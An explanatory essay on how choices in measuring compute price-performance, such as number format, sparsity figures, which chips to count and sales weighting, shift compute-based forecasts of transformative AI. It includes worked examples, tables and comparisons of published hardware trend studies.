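# How the way compute price-performance is measured changes AI timeline estimates

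## Where the price of computation enters an AI forecast

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated capability. Many timelines forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and many of these start from the cost of computing. The forecaster estimates how much computation a developer would need to build such a system, then the year in which a developer could afford it. Compute price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, enters at the second step. Published figures for it differ because analysts differ in what they count as computation and as its price.

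During a training run, computers pass batches of data through an AI model and adjust the model's internal numbers after each batch. Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* puts the training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs each second.

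Price-performance is usually measured as speed per dollar, because buyers pay for chips. A chip that costs $5,000 and performs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s provides 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar. Forecasters need FLOP per dollar, so they multiply this by the chip's working life. If the chip runs without a break for three years, or about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, the result is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A forecasting model from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the same value for 2023. At that price, GPT-3's arithmetic would cost about $900,000. Forecasters can avoid assuming a chip life by dividing the operations a chip performs in an hour by its hourly rent, but the rent also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit.

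### Why some forecasters count operations

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report set the pattern for forecasts of this kind. She told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that she uses the date when the computation needed to train a transformative model becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives. Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* traces the idea behind this proxy to Hans Moravec's 1976 essay on the role of raw power in intelligence.

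Part of the case for basing AI forecasts on computation is historical. Epoch AI noted in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report that many algorithms that succeeded in the deep learning era were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more computation. The same guide compares a roughly 10-billion-fold growth in training computation since 2010 with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size and training data, also give forecasters a reason to expect regular returns from larger training runs. Computation is also convenient to use in a forecast because it has a unit, unlike "data" and "algorithms".

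The comparison with algorithms is out of date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that software improvements cut the computation needed for a fixed capability by around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. At 10 times a year, software would be improving faster than training computation is growing. The essay also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and its author thinks better training data is the more likely explanation.

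Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Cotra's method, objected more fundamentally that he expected a paradigm change that no one could express as a multiplier on existing methods. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the record in 2026 and found no such shift so far. That counts in favour of the method over the years it has covered, but a forecaster who uses it for the next decade is assuming that progress will keep its current form.

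### The identity

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the framework as a product of three terms. In the vocabulary used here it reads:

**effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain**

Spending is the money a developer puts into computation for its largest training run. Multiplying it by FLOP per dollar gives the number of physical operations in the run. Multiplying that by a term for algorithmic progress gives effective compute. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed capability, whether from better algorithms or better data, and the term is usually set to 1 in a base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a 2025 run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms.

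The forecast date is the first year in which effective compute reaches the assumed requirement, with both measured in FLOP of the same base year. The forecast depends on the assumption, which Davidson states explicitly, that some amount of computation would have been enough to train the target system with 2020 methods.

Recent data fit the first two terms reasonably well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, training costs grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by about 1.49. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the dashboard's separate estimate that training computation grows by a factor of 5 a year. This is only a rough check, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the training figure in 2020.

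Whether the spending term accounts for the length of a training run depends on how spending is defined. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If "spending" means rent, or the share of a chip's life that the run uses up, a longer run costs more and the identity holds as written. If it means the purchase price of the cluster, a longer run yields more FLOP for the same money, and the forecaster needs a fourth term for run length. Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027, after which this source of growth would stop.

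### The level rule and the slope rule

Suppose each of the three terms grows at a steady rate. A quantity's doubling time is the number of years it takes to double, and a quantity with a doubling time of *d* years goes through 1/*d* doublings a year. (For a price, the equivalent is a halving time.) Because the terms multiply, their yearly doublings add. Call the sum *g*:

*g* = 1/*d*(spending) + 1/*d*(FLOP per dollar) + 1/*d*(algorithms)

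Now let *G* be the gap, the number of doublings between today's effective compute and the requirement. That is log2(requirement ÷ today's effective compute). The wait is distance over speed:

*T* = *G* / *g*

A forecaster can get FLOP per dollar wrong in its level or in its slope. Say the growth rates are right but the dataset understates today's FLOP per dollar by a factor of *k*. Effective compute is then *k* times higher than the forecaster thought, the gap is smaller by log2(*k*) doublings, and the date moves nearer by

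**log2(*k*) / *g* years.**

This is the level rule. It does not depend on *G*, so a factor-of-two error in a dataset moves the date by the same number of months whether the milestone is five years away or fifty.

A slope error changes *g* itself. If hardware in fact improves by an extra Δ doublings a year, the wait becomes *G*/(*g* + Δ), and the date moves nearer by

***T* × Δ / (*g* + Δ) years.**

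This is the slope rule. The shift is a fixed fraction of the wait, so it grows in proportion to the remaining gap.

Some numbers make the difference concrete. Let spending and algorithms each double every 2 years and FLOP per dollar every 2.5 years, which is close to what the biological anchors report assumed. Then *g* = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. If the requirement is 10 doublings away, about a thousandfold, the date is 10/1.4 = 7.1 years off. Doubling the measured level of FLOP per dollar brings it 1/1.4 = 0.7 years nearer. Replacing the 2.5-year hardware doubling time with 1.7 years, the figure on Epoch AI's dashboard, raises *g* to about 1.59 and makes the wait 6.3 years. At this distance the two corrections are worth nearly the same. At other distances they are not:

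| Gap in doublings | Growth still needed | Wait at *g* = 1.4 (years) | Wait if the level is twice as high | Wait if hardware doubles every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32× | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 14.3 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion× | 28.6 | 27.9 | 25.2 |

When the gap is smaller than about 8.4 doublings, or a factor of roughly 350, the factor-of-two error in the level matters more than the choice between doubling times of 2.5 and 1.7 years. For larger gaps, the doubling time matters more.

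The slope is also less settled than a single dashboard figure suggests. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), a paper on how much developers should spend on training, took its hardware growth rate from the same Epoch AI dashboard earlier in the year, when the figure was 1.37 times a year, a doubling time of about 2.2 years. In the example above, that rate gives a wait of 6.9 years instead of 6.3, so the revision moved the date by more than half a year.

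Both rules divide by *g*, so faster growth elsewhere shrinks the effect of any mistake about hardware prices. Astral Codex Ten compares the growth in effective compute that the early forecasts assumed, 3.6 times a year (1.8 doublings), with an estimate from newer data of 10.7 times a year (3.4 doublings). A factor-of-two level error shifts the forecast by about six and a half months at the slower rate and three and a half at the faster one.

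### Where steady growth breaks down

Real forecasts limit the growth of at least one of the three terms. In Cotra's model all three eventually level off, as *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, and Epoch AI's forecasting model caps the share of world output that a developer could spend on one training run. Suppose, in the example, that spending stops growing after five years. By then 7 of the 10 doublings are done. The other 3 proceed at 0.9 a year, so the wait is 8.3 years instead of 7.1. In this case, doubling the level of FLOP per dollar saves 1.1 years, because the saving comes at the end, when growth is slow. The faster hardware trend saves 1.4 years. Measurement choices therefore matter more in forecasts that extend past the period of spending growth.

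Most forecasters also treat the compute requirement as uncertain. Epoch AI's model repeatedly samples its inputs and estimates the probability of transformative AI by a given year as the share of samples in which effective compute has passed the requirement. If growth is steady and the same in every sample, an error in the level of price-performance shifts every date by the same amount. An error in its growth rate shifts later dates more, moving the near end of the distribution by months and the late tail by years.

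The way a forecaster converts FLOP/s to FLOP can also link level and slope. Epoch AI's model sets a chip's working life at 1.2/(*r* + 0.1) years, where *r* is the yearly growth in chip speed, on the reasoning that owners replace chips sooner when new ones improve quickly. Growth of 30% a year gives a life of three years, and growth of 49% gives two. So a forecaster who adopts the faster trend in this model also cuts today's FLOP per dollar by about a third. With *g* near 1.6, the level rule implies that this cut delays the forecast date by roughly four months, which offsets part of the gain from the faster slope.

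A harder problem is that the three terms may not be independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, and that computation limits experiments. In its model, the growth rate of the algorithmic term settles at a constant multiple of the growth rate of experimental computation, so cheaper chips speed up two terms at once. In the example, if the multiple is set so that the algorithmic term still doubles every 2 years at the old hardware trend, switching to a 1.7-year hardware doubling time shortens the wait to 5.9 years rather than 6.3. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker say the assumption is contestable, because research labour, human or automated, might drive progress without more computation.

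Their paper also gives an example of the slope rule. They forecast time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. Instead of extending the past trend, they used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, under which growth in computation slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The same slowdown delays the more distant milestone of an 80% success rate by seven years. Their forecast also depends on price-performance, since they convert future dollars into FLOP by assuming that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

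Whitfill and colleagues concede that converting dollars to FLOP "involves guesswork" about which chips a company used, how fully it used them and what it paid. To calculate FLOP per dollar, an analyst has to choose a number format, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The analyst must then decide which chips to count, whether to use purchase or rental prices, how much to reduce peak speed to account for utilisation, whether to adjust for qualities such as memory, and which years to fit the trend over. The analyst also has to check whether the forecast's term for algorithmic progress already includes some of the gain in price-performance. Choices that scale every year's figure equally change only the level of the trend, while those that treat old and new chips differently change its slope.

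## Choosing the number format

NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) released in 2022, performs 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and about 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The chip's price is the same either way, so its calculated price-performance is almost 15 times higher with 16-bit numbers.

### What the formats store

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few bits (the exponent) hold the scale, and the rest (the fraction) hold the digits. FP64 has 52 fraction bits, enough for about 16 decimal digits. FP32 has 23, for about 7 digits, and FP16 has 10, for about 3. An FP8 number can take at most 256 values and an FP4 number at most 16, so software usually stores a shared scaling factor for each small block of FP4 numbers. INT8 also uses 8 bits, but its values are the whole numbers from −128 to 127, and software has to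 keep track of the size of the step between them.

Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to fetch, and they need smaller multiplying circuits, so more of those circuits fit on a chip. On NVIDIA's P100, released in 2016, each instruction handles either two FP16 values or one FP32 value, and an FP64 instruction takes two clock cycles, according to Nyland of NVIDIA (AIwire, 2016). The speeds on NVIDIA's datasheet therefore double each time the number length halves, from 5.3 trillion operations a second in FP64 to 10.6 trillion in FP32 and 21.2 trillion in FP16.

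A year later NVIDIA added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. The first ones multiplied two 4×4 FP16 matrices and added a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The V100, the first chip with tensor cores, is eight times faster in FP16 than in FP32. Halving the bits accounts for a factor of two, and the tensor cores account for the remaining factor of four.

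Developers moved training to these formats because neural networks tolerate rounding. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) cites research going back to 2014 that found low precision sufficient for both training and running models. Many training runs use mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic in a short format and the sensitive parts in a longer one.

### Sparsity claims

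Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have also been able to skip multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. NVIDIA calls this feature sparsity and counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the advertised speed. The H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion FP16 operations a second, with an asterisk for sparsity. The dense figure, for data without that pattern, is about 990 trillion. NVIDIA's product page advertises a thousand trillion operations a second in TF32, a tensor-core format discussed below, and the dense speed is about 495 trillion.

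A forecaster should use dense speeds, because the forecast needs the number of operations a training run will carry out, and a run on ordinary data gets no speedup from sparsity. The asterisked sparse numbers also appear in careful work. An Epoch AI page on hardware trends lists the H100 as 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32, which matches the sparse figure, but the speeds in the page's own table give a factor of about 30.

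Using sparse figures for newer chips raises both the estimated level of price-performance and its growth rate, because NVIDIA's older chips have no sparse figure. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of this hardware, found that FP16 speed per dollar grew 41% a year without sparsity and 50% with it. In the previous section's example, where the requirement is ten doublings away, the wait is 6.7 years at the dense rate and 6.3 years at the sparse rate.

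### One set of chips, four trends

The table below gives dense speeds for five NVIDIA flagships. Its last column is Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure the US government uses to decide which chips need an export licence. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. Regulators use the format that gives the highest result and don't count speedups from sparsity.

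| Chip | Release | FP32 | FP16 | Shortest floating-point format | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 21.2 (FP16) | 339 |
| V100 | June 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | 125 (FP16) | 2,000 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 312 (FP16) | 4,992 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 67 | 990 | 1,979 (FP8) | about 15,800 |
| B300 | August 2025 | 80 | 2,250 | 14,000 (FP4) | 56,000 |
| **Fitted doubling time** | | **3.1 years** | **1.5 years** | **1.1 years** | **1.4 years** |

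Speeds are in trillions of operations a second. The P100, V100 and H100 figures come from NVIDIA's datasheets, with the H100's sparse speeds halved. The A100 figures and the B300's FP32 speed come from Epoch AI's hardware data, and the other B300 figures come from Del Sozzo and colleagues. Using Epoch AI's slightly higher FP16 speed for the B300, 2,500, would still give a fitted doubling time of 1.5 years. Each doubling time comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the five values.

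These are trends in speed. Newer chips cost more, so price-performance grew more slowly than speed in every column. A chip's price is the same whichever format the analyst picks, so dividing by price lowers every column by the same number of doublings a year and doesn't change the differences between them. FP16 speed gained about 0.34 more doublings a year than FP32 speed. In the running example, which starts from a hardware doubling time of 2.5 years, adding 0.34 doublings a year brings the date 1.4 years nearer. The gap between FP32 and the shortest format is about 0.61 doublings a year, and adding that brings the date 2.2 years nearer.

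Much of the FP16 trend comes from the jump between the P100 and the V100. FP16 speed rose almost sixfold in those 14 months because the V100 had tensor cores. If the fit starts at the V100, the FP16 doubling time lengthens from 1.5 years to 1.9.

Even the label "FP32" is ambiguous. In 2020 NVIDIA introduced a 19-bit format for its tensor cores called TF32, which has the range of FP32 and the precision of FP16. The B300 performs about 1,125 trillion TF32 operations a second, compared with 80 trillion in ordinary FP32. An analyst who puts TF32 speeds in the FP32 column for the last three chips gets a doubling time of 1.3 years instead of 3.1.

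### What the published trends found

The disagreement over formats goes back to *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal for AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. Bergal collected 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs from 2011 to early 2020, mostly from online retailers, and adjusted them for inflation. She discarded the cheapest 5% of offers because they were probably one-off discounts, took the lowest remaining price per unit of speed in each period of 10 or 30 days, and fitted an exponential curve.

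She estimated that a tenfold fall in price took about 17 years for FP32, 10 years for FP16 and 5 years for FP16 fused multiply-add. A fused multiply-add is a single instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. It is the only arithmetic that tensor cores do, so the last series is effectively FP16 with tensor cores included. These rates imply halving times of 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years, which Epoch AI later restated as 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years. In both versions, the choice of arithmetic changes the measured rate of progress by a factor of more than two.

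Bergal doubted that the faster rates would last. She thought the FP16 trend might be a "catching up" effect, as chip designers gave more of each chip to 16-bit arithmetic. The rates also cover different periods, since her FP32 series starts in 2011 and both FP16 series start in 2015.

In 2022 Epoch AI repeated the comparison on a larger dataset and found almost no difference: FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs, and FP16 speed per dollar doubled every 2.30 years across the 91 GPUs with FP16 data. Epoch AI attributed Bergal's 1.8-year figure to her method, which follows only the cheapest chips at each date and therefore, by Epoch AI's count, uses nine data points.

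The criticism is fair. Bergal's 95% interval for the fused multiply-add series, 4 to 5.2 years per tenfold fall, looks narrow, but the same few cards can hold the record for months, so many of its data points repeat the same information. But Epoch AI's own result is weaker than it sounds. Its 95% interval for the FP16 doubling time runs from 1.69 to 3.62 years, which includes both the 1.8 years it was disputing and doubling times much longer than its FP32 trend. With 91 GPUs, the study could not have detected a moderate difference between the formats. In the running example, the two ends of the FP16 interval put the date 6.3 and 7.8 years away.

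Del Sozzo and colleagues had more data, covering 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025, with release prices for 68 of them. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years in FP16 and every 1.67 years in FP32. Speed per dollar grew 41% a year in FP16 and 31% in FP32, doubling about every 2.0 and 2.5 years. In the example, those rates give waits of 6.7 and 7.2 years, so the choice of format moves the date by about six months.

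They use tensor-core speeds wherever a chip has tensor cores and count TF32 as FP32, which is why their FP32 trend is so much steeper than the one in the table above. They also use FP32 speeds in place of FP16 speeds for the years before 2016, when NVIDIA's chips had no FP16 circuits. This reflects what a buyer could get at the time, but it means that their FP16 series starts as an FP32 series and then jumps by what they call roughly an order of magnitude when FP16 circuits and tensor cores arrive.

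Epoch AI, which treats ordinary and tensor-core speeds separately, finds that FP16 speed grows 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues find 62%. Part of that gap comes from the selection of chips, which the next section covers.

### A step or a slope?

Epoch AI's 2023 report compared each AI chip's speed in newer formats with its own FP32 speed. On average, chips were about 5 times faster in TF32, 8 times in FP16 on tensor cores, 13 times in INT8 and 18 times in INT4. The H100's gains were above average, at about 7 times in TF32, 15 times in FP16 and 30 times in INT8. FP32 speed has historically doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals almost seven years of progress at that rate.

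According to the report, bit width alone does not explain these ratios. Chips also gained matrix instructions and data compression, and NVIDIA optimised the H100 for the short formats at the expense of FP32. Bergal had noted that a chip has limited space, so transistors that serve one format are not available for another. The trend in any single format therefore partly reflects designers moving space from FP32 to shorter formats, which makes FP32 progress look slower and FP16 progress look faster.

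Suppose FP16 circuits and tensor cores together gave a one-time eightfold gain, or three doublings, and chip prices did not absorb it. Averaged over the 18 years of data, that step accounts for about 0.17 of the 0.49 doublings a year that make up the measured 41% annual growth. Without it, FP16 price-performance would have doubled about every three years, and the wait in the example would be 7.5 years instead of 6.7. This estimate is rough, and a regression may give a jump in the middle of the period more weight than simple averaging does. Still, a forecaster who extends the 41% trend is assuming another gain as large as the one from tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their own trends will continue, for much the same reason.

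The clearest example of a one-time jump being mistaken for a steady trend is Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 he presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion FP16 operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion FP4 operations a second on the B200. That is a doubling time of 0.8 years. But the B200 figure includes a factor of two from sparsity and a nominal factor of four from using numbers a quarter as long. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, a doubling time of 1.1 years, and that still includes the gain from introducing tensor cores.

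*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) is safer because it keeps the two gains separate. It gives a two-year doubling time for hardware price-performance and mentions low-precision formats as an additional gain of up to ten times.

### When a shorter format is a real gain

A training run's FLOP count doesn't reflect how many bits each number uses. A shorter format is therefore a real gain if the model reaches the same quality with about the same number of operations. If the run needs 30% more operations, the speedup is divided by 1.3.

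Mixed precision also limits the gain. If a developer moves 90% of a run's operations from FP16 to FP4 on a B300, which is 6.2 times faster in FP4 than in FP16, the whole run gets only 4.1 times faster, because the remaining FP16 operations take up a larger share of the time.

Developers have trained large models in FP16 for years, so there is good evidence that it works for training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did most of the arithmetic for training its V3 model in FP8 in 2024. The FP4 column is the least reliable for forecasting training costs. Epoch AI observed in 2023 that developers often train at higher precision than the hardware allows, because lower precision reduces accuracy, and that the shortest formats had been adopted mainly for running finished models.

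Gains from shorter numbers must also end. The shortest floating-point format in the table went from 8 bits in 2022 to 4 in 2025. At that pace it would reach a single bit, the shortest possible length, in the early 2030s. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that accuracy falls as numbers shrink, and that converting to short formats takes extra work that varies with the data. So it makes sense to fit the slope in one fixed format and add any future format change as a one-time shift in the level. A developer who moves from FP16 to FP8 at full benefit doubles FLOP per dollar once, which makes the example's date 0.7 years earlier under the level rule.

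### Is a 4-bit operation worth a quarter of a 16-bit one?

TPP weights each operation by its bit length, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. On the P100 this removes the need to choose a format, because FP64, FP32 and FP16 all give a TPP of 339. On the H100 it does so only within the tensor cores, where FP16 and FP8 both give about 15,800. FP32 outside the tensor cores gives about 2,100.

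On the B300, halving the number of bits doesn't always double the speed, even inside the tensor cores. The chip is twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, but 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Its total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by bit length, is therefore 36,000 in both FP16 and FP8 but 56,000 in FP4. The regulators' rule takes the higher figure, so TPP rose 3.5-fold from the H100 to the B300, while FP16 speed rose 2.3-fold. Someone who trains in FP16 would get only the smaller gain.

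Hardware cost is also the wrong test for this forecast. If FP4 trains a model as well as FP16, a 4-bit operation is as useful as a 16-bit one, and TPP undervalues it fourfold. If training fails in FP4, the operation should count for nothing. A weight of one quarter would be correct if an FP4 run needed four times as many operations as an FP16 run, but nothing in the design of TPP makes that likely. TPP suits its original purpose, which is to stop chip designers from getting under an export threshold by changing formats.

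The B300 performs 2,250 trillion FP16 operations a second. Its TPP converts to 3,500 trillion 16-bit equivalents a second, and using that figure instead would move the example's date about half a year nearer. Counting each FP8 operation as a full operation would move the date 0.7 years nearer, and doing the same for FP4 would move it 1.9 years.

### Reading the Our World in Data chart

Many readers first see compute prices in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart built on Epoch AI's data. It shows peak FP32 speed per dollar of purchase price, in 2024 dollars, for GPUs used to train large models or designed for machine learning. According to the chart's notes, modern training uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic, so real performance may be higher than the chart shows.

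The H100 is about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32. A forecaster who uses the chart's H100 figure for AI training therefore starts almost four doublings too low, which puts the example's date 2.8 years too late. The understatement has also grown over time, since FP16 was twice as fast as FP32 on the P100, 8 times as fast on the V100 and 28 times as fast on the B300. This makes the chart's slope too shallow for estimating the price of AI training, and multiplying every point by the same factor would not fix it.

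FP32 has the advantage of a long record, since every GPU in these datasets supports it, including those older than FP16 circuits. The chart is a fair guide to the price of general-purpose arithmetic, but only a lower bound on how much training compute a dollar buys. The same caution applies to the widely repeated claim that GPU speed per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) includes this claim, which is an FP32 figure from Epoch AI's 2022 study.

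## Choosing which chips to count

With the number format fixed, a price-performance trend still depends on which chips the analyst puts in the dataset. A gaming card, NVIDIA's datacenter flagship and a chip that Google designs for its own use can differ by a factor of ten or more in peak speed per dollar, and AI developers have moved between them over time. Analysts choose among these populations:

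- every graphics chip with a known price, counted once however many units it sold
- the chips with the best speed per dollar on sale each month
- the chips that developers used to train notable AI models, or that manufacturers clearly made for AI
- all AI chips sold, weighted by what buyers spent on each
- chips that a company designs for itself, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium, which analysts can track separately or include in the weighted average

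### Counting every model once

The 2.5-year doubling time comes from Epoch AI's 2022 study, which compared all GPUs with two subsets. Epoch AI merged lists of 223 GPUs from the Median Group, a research organisation, and 413 from a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues, then removed the duplicates. It also dropped cards released before 2006, because they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs and it could not check their speeds against datasheets. That left 470 GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, released from 2006 to 2021, each with a price and a peak FP32 speed.

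To find the GPUs used in machine learning, the researchers went through 75 papers on milestone models and found 42 different GPUs, 26 of which were in their dataset. Their "top" GPUs are the 57 that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in some month, so "top" means best value rather than fastest.

| Population | GPUs | Doubling time of FP32 speed per dollar (years) | 95% interval | Wait in the running example (years) |
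|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 | 7.1 |
| Machine learning GPUs | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 | 6.7 |
| Best value each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 | 7.5 |

The choice of which chips to count moves the example's date by about nine months. The interval for machine learning GPUs alone is twice as wide, from 6.1 to 7.6 years, so 26 cards are too few to show that these GPUs improved faster than the rest.

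Epoch AI also discounted the faster figure because the older GPUs in the machine learning papers had middling price-performance for their time, while the recent ones were among the best. It suggested that laboratories had begun to spend more on top hardware, which would make the GPUs in papers improve faster than the GPUs on sale. This effect could easily be large enough to explain the difference. If all GPUs double in price-performance every 2.5 years, they go through four doublings in ten years. If laboratories also switch from average cards to cards that are twice as good during those ten years, the cards they use go through five doublings, a doubling time of 2.0 years. A laboratory can make that switch only once, so a forecaster who extends the 2.07-year trend is assuming that buyers will keep finding better and better bargains relative to the market.

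That is a good reason not to extend the figure, but it only covers FP32. Laboratories bought the newer cards partly for their tensor cores, which FP32 speeds leave out, so the study provides little evidence of how fast AI arithmetic was getting cheaper.

The slower trend among the best-value cards is harder to explain, and the study does not explain it. At the fitted rates, speed per dollar rose about 69-fold over fifteen years across all GPUs and about 34-fold among the best-value cards, so their lead over the average card halved. Epoch AI concluded that doubling times below 2 years or above 3 years were implausible, and settled on about 2.5 years.

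In its 2023 report on machine learning hardware, Epoch AI found nearly the same gap in slope, with FP32 price-performance doubling every 2.1 years for 33 AI chips (interval 1.6 to 2.9) and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. It also found a gap in level, with lower price-performance for the AI chips. The best chip in the report was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FP32 operations per dollar over a two-year life. An H100 bought for $30,000 gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ on the same basis, or one-thirtieth as much. By the level rule, using the gaming card would move the example's date 3.5 years earlier.

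Few developers could take advantage of that bargain, because large training runs spread one model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. An H100 can send data to its neighbours seven times as fast as the standard connection, PCIe 5.0. Comparing chips in FP32 also favours the Radeon. In the 4-bit INT4 format, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card with tensor cores, performs about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon. Counting only the best-value chips suits forecasts about work that fits on a single card, but it can be badly misleading in forecasts of large training runs.

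### Datacenter chips only

Del Sozzo and colleagues exclude gaming cards by counting only NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs. They argue that Epoch AI's later dataset, which mixes about 170 devices from several vendors, gives too much weight to chips that few people use. The treatment of tensor cores explains part of the gap in FP16 speed growth, and Del Sozzo's narrower selection explains the rest.

Most of the gap disappears after dividing by price:

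| | Speed, growth per year | | Speed per dollar, growth per year | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
| FP16 | 62% | 36% | 41% | 30% |
| FP32 | 51% | 28% | 31% | 30% |

The release prices of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs rose about 15% a year, so buyers paid for much of the extra speed. In the running example, the FP16 price-performance figures give waits of 6.7 and 7.3 years for the two populations, while the FP32 figures give almost the same date for both. The choice of population matters far more if a forecaster extrapolates chip speed instead of speed per dollar.

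Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted trends to the fastest GPU of each year. The FP16 speed of these GPUs grew 69% a year, faster than that of the full set, but their prices rose 23% a year. Their speed per dollar therefore grew about 38% a year, slightly less than the 41% for all datacenter GPUs, which moves the example's date by only two months.

Their criticism of Epoch AI also applies to their own method. Their regression counts each of NVIDIA's many variants once, so a card that sold in small numbers affects the slope as much as the H100 does. Avoiding this requires sales figures.

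### Weighting by sales

In 2026 Epoch AI published a series that follows the average dollar spent on AI chips. It covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon over the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it calculates:

**performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

TPP is the export-control measure described above, and spending is in constant 2025 dollars. A chip that accounts for a tenth of a quarter's spending gets a tenth of the weight in that quarter's average. The average rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar to about 1.4 × 10¹². A fitted exponential gives growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which is a doubling time of 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the growth rate is 45%. This is the figure from Epoch AI's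 dashboard that the running example has used as its faster hardware trend.

Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which began shipping in late 2024. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

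Very little of this came from any one chip getting cheaper. Epoch AI's estimates have the price of an H100 falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which together with inflation gave buyers 25% more performance per constant dollar. Over the same period the average across all chips rose 2.5-fold. The remaining factor of two came from a change in the mix, as buyers moved to newer or cheaper chips. (Epoch AI holds the price of every other chip fixed, so the series misses any later discounts on them.)

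US export rules caused some of the change in the mix of chips. Under those rules, NVIDIA sold Chinese buyers the H20, a chip with reduced performance that offered about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. H20s made up about 10% of spending in the second quarter of 2024. Without them, that quarter's average would have been 8% higher, and the flat period would have looked less flat. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, and its sales collapsed. The average rose 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025, but only 30% if H20s are left out of both, so about a quarter of the rise came from the drop in H20 sales.

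The three years of data behind this trend contain roughly one change of generation, from the H100 to Blackwell, and the fitted rate depends on where in that change the data begin and end. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year, against the fitted 49%. In the running example, the 36% to 66% interval gives waits of 6.9 to 5.8 years. Extending the 6% rate of the early period would have given 9.2 years, and extending the later doubling would have given 5.0. Epoch AI estimated its interval by resampling the data, but neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts the doubling time across chip generations since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years and counts Blackwell as a continuation of that trend.

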